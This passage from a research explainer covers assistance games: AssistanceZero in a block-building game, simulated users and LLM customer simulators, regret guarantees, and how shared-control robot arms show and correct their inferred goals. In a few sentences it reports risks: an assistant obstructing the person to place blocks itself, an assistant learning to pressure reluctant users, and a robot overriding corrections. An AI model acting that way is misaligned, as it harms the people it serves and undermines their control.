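If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at an empty position, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At a probability of 0.4, it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait until the person's actions reveal more. The assistant needs little information about the house to dig out the foundations, but a lot to add the last decorations.

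The network learns what people's actions reveal about the house by practising with a simulated person whose blueprint the training software knows.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with a behaviour-cloned person and tested them on 1,000 new houses with the same simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
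|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Standard method with extra tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

The standard method had to learn both to predict the house and to act on that prediction from the same noisy score. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The tuned version rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

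### Which simulated person makes the best partner?

The researchers compared eight simulated people. Two were reward-based and built the house as efficiently as they could. One of them was approximately Boltzmann-rational, and the other used AlphaZero, a method developed for games such as chess and Go. Three were clones, trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. One clone was trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions, and one on both.

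The last three used piKL, which combines a clone with a search for actions that make progress on the house. The search favours actions to which the clone assigns a high probability. The table shows one piKL model and one clone, both based on all the recordings.

| Simulated person | Log loss on people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
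| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

A log loss of 1.89 means that the clone typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action a person took. The approximately Boltzmann-rational model, the standard human model, typically assigned it a probability of about one in 200,000. That is a poor result, but people choosing among thousands of block placements have many equally good options, so a model that predicts a different building order will look badly wrong.

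The clone predicted single actions best but built much more slowly than people. Small errors compound, because each one can lead to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the next prediction is worse. If a clone strayed from human behaviour on 1% of steps, it would stray at least once in 63% of 100-step runs.

Adding search largely solved this problem, though the close match with people's speed partly results from tuning. One setting controls how strongly the clone constrains the search. The simulated person completed 60% of the house in five minutes with a weaker constraint and 36% with a stronger one. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value in between, partly because it matched people's speed.

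They then trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how much work the assistant saved the person. Those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. The test somewhat favours piKL because six of the eight test partners derive from the same 18 sessions.

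### Real builders and their corrections

Sixteen people each built one house five times. The first build was for practice. They then built it once alone, once with the piKL-trained assistant, once with an assistant that imitated the recorded human helper, and once with an expert human, in varying order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitates the human helper | 1.7 |
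| AssistanceZero, trained with piKL | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. Simulation had predicted that AssistanceZero would outperform the imitating assistant. With piKL as the simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and the imitating assistant about 3%. So piKL was good enough for picking the better of two very different assistants. The study doesn't show that piKL was necessary, since participants never tried an assistant trained with a plain clone instead.

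Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. That one correction changed the estimate for a whole row of blocks because the network had learned which blocks tend to belong together, whereas pressing stop in the earlier backwards-joystick example hardly changed the robot's belief. But if someone broke a block by accident, the assistant could wrongly remove others too. The evidence consists of participants' comments and examples, so it doesn't show how often the assistant misinterpreted a correction.

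The participants' houses were new to the assistant, but they also came from the same collection as its training houses, and the blueprint never changed. The test would have been harder if participants had wanted to build a bridge, or had changed their minds about the roof.

### What the recordings leave out

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people, and Laidlaw and colleagues recorded people working alone or with one skilled helper. Neither group recorded people working with the assistant it later trained. A new assistant makes new mistakes, and the recordings can't show how people react to them.

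The clones were least reliable in unusual situations. In Overcooked, some repeated the same action endlessly, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in one place. An agent that planned its moves around one clone got stuck in loops when paired with the other, although both clones came from the same set of games. The agent did well only when it had an exact model of its partner.

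Training can make these errors matter more, because the assistant looks for whatever earns the most reward with the simulated person. Suppose a robot arm can hand over a cup in the usual way, which works 80% of the time, or in ten odd ways that nobody has recorded, each of which works half the time. For each odd way, there is a one in ten chance that the clone wrongly predicts 95% success. There is then a 65% chance that at least one odd way looks better than the usual one. If so, the arm will learn to use an odd way that fails half the time with real people.

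Carroll and colleagues suggest repeatedly recording people with the current assistant and retraining the clone on the new recordings. They also suggest training the assistant with several human models, which needn't be accurate individually as long as together they cover the ways people might behave. For an assistive arm, the first approach means asking a disabled user to put up with the early versions.

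### Language models as simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in a similar game, with a language model playing the user. Developers already use such simulated users to test software assistants. But *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) pointed out that few studies had directly compared simulated users with real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models on τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service assistant handles flight bookings and shop orders. The people and the models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant. GPT-4o differed from the people in ways that were typical of the models tested.

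| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated customers also tended to volunteer all their details at once and rarely complained. This made the assistant's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with the simulated customers.

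Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into a score out of 100. The best model scored 76.0, whereas separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored lower, between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small trial, describing the known differences between models and people in the prompt made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

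These people were playing a role, so their behaviour doesn't show how people decide whether they want something at all. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom later paid. Chen gave a language model the start of each conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and had another model classify the real and simulated messages.

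The simulation was close for customers who eventually paid. For those who didn't, it produced too few messages showing resistance (13.5%, compared with 25.1% of the real ones) and too many showing someone weighing up the purchase (40.1%, compared with 21.9%). Telling the model that it could lose interest reduced the average error, but mostly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant, and it still didn't identify who was about to leave.

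The study covers one company and relies on a language model to classify short messages, though the result held when Chen used a different model. An assistant trained with such customers would learn that pressure works and would get little practice at recognising a user who doesn't want its help. It might treat a curt "not now" as interest.

Better simulations may be possible, but small improvements are difficult to measure. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tries to capture what is distinctive about each user, and uses a language model to score how closely a simulated conversation matches the real one. The researchers agreed with the scores 80.5% of the time when two simulations differed by one point, and 97.4% of the time when the gap was three points or more. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then checking the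 conclusions on a smaller set of tasks with people.

### A guarantee that depends on the user

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) specify how the human should behave, so they need no recordings. They then prove what the human and the assistant can achieve together. Their assistance game repeats over many rounds, and the human's preference may change from one round to the next. In each round, the assistant responds to the human's action, and both then see the reward.

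They measure success by assistance regret:

assistance regret = α × (reward from the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward the pair earned)

Suppose an arm can fetch a cup, a bottle or a jar, but the user can only push left or right. Over 100 evenings, the user wants the cup 50 times, the bottle 30 times and the jar 20 times, and each correct fetch scores 1. The best fixed arrangement uses left for the cup and right for the bottle, which scores 80. If the user and arm together scored 60, their regret at α = 1 is 20.

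The guarantee uses α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so regret is measured against about 63% of the best reward. That is about 51 in this example, which makes the regret −9. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so in the long run the pair earns on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed arrangement would have earned.

The 63% comes from the problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. Here each set contains the preferences that one response would satisfy, and k is the number of signals the human can send. Choosing the set that adds the most uncovered items each time closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. No efficient method can guarantee more than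 63% for every such game, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. The limit matters less for small problems like the arm in the example, where a computer could check all 72 possible pairs of policies.

The human has a demanding part to play:

- They have to know what every combination of actions would have been worth to them in each round.
- They have to use an algorithm to calculate a joint plan for both players from their past preferences, and follow their own half of it.
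- They must change this plan only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up.
- Their preferences must not depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

The last condition is broken if a user comes to like juice because the robot served it, and the guarantee can then fail. In a game with ten preferences and nine signals, an opponent who picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds can hold the pair to an average of half a point per round. The best fixed arrangement would earn at least 0.9, and the guaranteed 63% of that is 0.57. This is a worst case, because real users don't choose their preferences to defeat the robot.

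Learning may also be very slow. Halving the limit on average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of plan. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, then without such a code the limit guarantees the user of the three-object arm nothing for about the first four billion rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the limit may be loose in how it depends on the number of actions.

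The assistant's half of the method could still be useful with someone who never runs the algorithm. For each action the user might take, it learns which response earns the most reward. If the user confuses the joystick's directions and pushes left whenever they want the bottle, the arm learns to bring the bottle after a left push, without any model of why the user pushes left. This requires feedback after every delivery on how much the user valued the result, which a joystick doesn't provide.

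## How can the user see and correct what the robot believes?

A user who could see what the robot had inferred could correct it before it fetched the wrong thing. Most shared-control arms show what they have inferred only through their motion, which is often ambiguous. Suppose a cup and a pill bottle stand 8 cm apart, 50 cm in front of the hand. If the arm heads straight for one of them, halfway there it is only about 4 cm from the path to the other.

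Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, point out that when users can't see the robot's guess about which object they want, this causes problems whether the guess is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the user finds out only once the arm has clearly turned towards the wrong object, and then has to steer it back. If it is right, the user can't tell, and keeps steering when they could have let go. In their simulation, participants steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets while the software helped along the most direct path. Halfway there, participants said in only 38% of trials that the robot had understood them. They correctly named the target it had inferred in 54% of trials, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

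### Displaying the guess

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of telling the user what the robot has inferred. The 25 participants steered a robot arm with a joystick while it guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In one task they put groceries on two shelves, and in the other they picked recycling out of a cluttered group of objects. The four versions used the same software for guessing and helping, and differed only in their feedback. The last two columns show how many participants liked each version best.

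| Version | What the user saw or heard | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | No help and no feedback | 4% | 8% |
| Help only | No feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Simple picture | A box around the likeliest object, on a tablet | 24% | 48% |
| Detailed picture | Boxes around every candidate, with confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Simple speech | The object's name whenever the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
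| Detailed speech | Names and confidence scores of the likelier objects | 0% | 8% |

In both tasks, all four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the participant's goal, and significantly reduced the number of times the guess switched. (Fewer switches alone would not show improvement, since a robot that kept a wrong guess would also switch rarely.) The four kinds didn't differ significantly, so naming the most likely object was enough. Since the software was identical, the improvement must have come from participants, who steered differently once they knew what the robot had inferred.

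Feedback had less effect on trust. Only the simple picture raised it significantly, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

### Interpreting a user who can see the guess

If a display of the robot's beliefs changes how people steer, a model of how they steer without the display no longer fits. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, measured this change and then adjusted the model. When the robot showed its belief in each object as a percentage, 25 people watching an animated arm online were more willing to let it continue alone, and 10 people steering a real arm gave fewer inputs.

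The usual model assumes that users prefer inputs with a low cost:

cost of an input = change in distance to the goal + effort

With a display, the researchers multiply the effort by the robot's belief in that goal:

cost of an input = change in distance to the goal + belief in the goal × effort

Pushing wastes effort if the robot is already going to the right place, but is worthwhile if it isn't. A push is therefore slight evidence against whatever the display shows. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.90 that the user wants the cup, and the user's push of size 1 brings the hand equally close to the cup and the bottle. The probability stays at 0.90 under the usual model but falls to 0.80 under the new one at β = 1.

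In this formula, letting go of the controls doesn't change the robot's belief, because doing nothing carries no penalty under any goal. The robot responds to letting go separately, by gradually taking a larger share of control until the user pushes again.

Twelve people tried the system on three kitchen tasks. They needed significantly fewer inputs than with the display alone, and felt that the robot predicted their goals better. The result supports the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the new human model contributed, because the system also included the rule for sharing control.

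### Moving so that the guess is obvious

A display needs a screen or a speaker, and the user has to attend to it. Liu and colleagues instead make the arm's motion legible, which means that someone watching can tell early on where it is going. The robot considers moves in a range of directions around the direct path to the likeliest goal, and scores each one:

legibility = ln [P(move | inferred goal) / P(move | most easily confused goal)]

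The probabilities come from a Boltzmann-rational model of the user, which the robot applies to its own moves. A move is legible if a user who wanted the inferred goal would be much more likely to make it than a user who wanted anything else. The robot then picks the move with the highest total of

λ × legibility − distance left to the inferred goal

where λ sets how much clarity matters. At λ = 0, the arm takes the direct path.

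Suppose the cup and the bottle are both 40 cm ahead of the hand, with the cup 4 cm to the left and the bottle 4 cm to the right. If the arm heads straight for the cup, its first centimetre of movement brings it 1 cm closer to the cup and 0.98 cm closer to the bottle, so the user learns almost nothing about which one it is reaching for. If it swings 30° further left, it gets 0.86 cm closer to the cup but only 0.74 cm closer to the bottle. That difference is about six times as large, but the arm approaches the cup more slowly. With β = 1, the best direction is about 11° to the left of the direct path at λ = 1, and about 42° at λ = 5.

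In the simulation, 20 participants tried three values of λ. They gave the ratings out of 10.

| λ | Said the robot understood them | Named the inferred target | Intuitiveness | Quality of collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Some participants found the robot too assertive at λ = 10, so the clearest motion wasn't necessarily the best help.

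Fifteen people then steered a real arm to one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Compared with direct motion, legible motion at λ = 1 reduced their effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. In the simulation, effort meant the average strength of the input over a trial. If effort was defined the same way here, total input fell by only about 18%, because participants steered for longer.

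Both tests used two targets, so the arm could easily swing away from the wrong one. If a jar stood between the cup and the bottle, an arm heading for the jar couldn't swing away from either without swinging towards the other.

Liu and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that legible motion could then make the mistake more obvious but harder to resist, because their robot takes more control as it grows more confident and nears the goal. The user's share of control can fall from 60% to 20%, at which point they would have to push at four times the robot's speed just to hold the arm still. The robot also takes over completely whenever the user lets go, however unsure it is, so a user who stops to rest their hand lets it act on its guess.

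Legible motion may help people less when they supervise a robot than when they steer it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, and grab the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. Legible motion didn't significantly improve their judgement of which attempts would fail. This may be because they could wait until the arm was nearly over a hole, but with ten people in each condition, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

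### When people step in

Participants' corrections depended on how capable the robot seemed. Without help, the robot would have failed on 75% of attempts for half of the participants and on 25% for the other half.

| | Less capable robot | More capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that participants didn't correct | 11% | 3% |
| Successes that participants corrected anyway | 2% | 10% |

The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

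The rates in the table imply that when participants left the less capable robot alone, it was about to fail 26% of the time, compared with 1% for the more capable one. (The paper reports 4% and 7%, which don't fit its own rates.) A robot that treats a lack of correction as approval would therefore learn the wrong thing most often when it is least capable.

The moment at which someone steps in can also be informative. Suppose the arm passes over the cup on its way to the bottle. A user who grabs it just after it passes the cup probably wants the cup, even if the direction of their first tug is unclear. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on 3,585 recorded corrections from a similar task with 120 participants. They combined two models:

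- The timing model uses seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it is heading straight for a given goal. It estimates how likely a person with that goal would be to step in at each moment.
- The spatial model uses where the person takes hold of the gripper, and how they first move it, to predict where they will let go. It infers the goal from that.

With equal prior belief in every goal, the combined estimate is

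P(goal | correction) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(grip and first movement | goal)^0.2

For corrections that began in the first 90% of the robot's path, the combined estimate was significantly closer to the true goal, measured by KL divergence, than either model's estimate alone. When the researchers included later corrections, the combined estimate was worse than the spatial model's, because people who step in that late usually grab the gripper near the goal. Timing also did not improve the estimate once the robot knew where the person had let go.

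With the combined model, the robot can therefore infer the goal earlier, as a correction begins, and help to complete the correction. This works only if the person steps in reasonably early, and many participants waited until the arm had almost finished. The researchers have yet to try the method on a robot that responds in real time. They also chose the exponents that gave the lowest error on corrections in the first 80% of the path, which somewhat favours the combined model over that range.

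The timing model also leaves out how capable the robot seems. In the 60-person study by Wang and colleagues, when the motion was direct or legible, people corrected the more capable robot with about 15% of its path left and the less capable one with about 4% left. A timing model fitted to a less capable robot could therefore lead to wrong inferences about the user once the robot improved.

### Asking about one part of the reward

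The methods so far help the user correct the robot's guess about the current goal. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for mistakes in a reward the robot has learned from demonstrations. Suppose a user shows a robot arm how to carry coffee past a laptop. The cup is nearly upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies between 12 and 48 cm. The user may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it.

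The researchers represent this by giving each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(sum over features of β × weight × value of the feature)

If the user doesn't care about the laptop, its weight is 0. If they weren't paying attention to it, its β is 0. The product is 0 either way, so the demonstrations can't show which is true, and the robot has to ask:

1. It measures how much each relevant feature varies across the demonstrations. A language model can first remove features that are unlikely to matter.
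2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to the feature, and uses Bayes' rule to find the features that the user most probably neglected.
3. It tells the user, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.
4. It learns the reward again from all the demonstrations. For the laptop, it assumes a high β in the new ones and a low β in the old ones. For the other features, it does the reverse.

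In simulations where demonstrators had neglected one feature, the method recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. But it can detect only inconsistency. If the user always passed too close to the laptop, the distance would hardly vary, and the robot would infer that the user had taught that feature carefully.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm, guiding it by hand after three kinds of request. The middle column shows how much their demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

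| Request | Change in reward | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for demonstrations | −0.018 | 2 |
| Shows the path it would take, then asks | −0.016 | 5 |
| Names the uncertain feature, then asks | +0.021 | 5 |

Naming the feature gave significantly better results than the other two requests, but the gain was small and came largely from step 4. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, those that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the rest. When they applied the special weights after every kind of request, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by letting the robot assume what the user was attending to.

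The experimenters always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show how well the robot finds it. They had also told participants that the laptop mattered. A user at home might not care about it, and Merker and colleagues suggest the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

### The price of seeing and answering

The robot also needs a model of the user to interpret answers. Some participants took the request about the laptop to mean showing a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. The robot weights both responses as equally reliable evidence about the laptop.

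Answering the robot's questions also takes time. Each demonstration after an explanation took about 17 seconds, so answering one question with three demonstrations took nearly a minute. Participants didn't report a lower workload than with the other requests. Many people who need an assistive arm couldn't guide it by hand, so they would need another way to answer.

Displays draw the user's attention away from the task. One participant in the study by Belsare and colleagues couldn't concentrate because of the detailed speech. Others liked brief spoken cues because they could keep looking at the objects. A user who ignores the display can also mislead a robot that assumes they have read it. In the earlier example, a user who wants the cup but keeps pushing forward out of habit lowers the robot's belief that they want the cup from 0.90 to 0.60 in three pushes.

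Users may also adapt to the display without correcting the robot's model. This helps someone who has the joystick backwards, because they can see the wrong object light up and push the other way. It helps less if the user wants a jar that isn't in the goal set. They might steer until the display shows the cup, let the arm move most of the way, and then take over. The robot would infer that the user was reliable and wanted the cup, so it would never estimate the low β that might have exposed the missing goal. The studies of displays and legible motion couldn't reveal this problem, since participants always wanted something in the goal set. A "none of these" button next to the display would at least let users report that their goal is missing.
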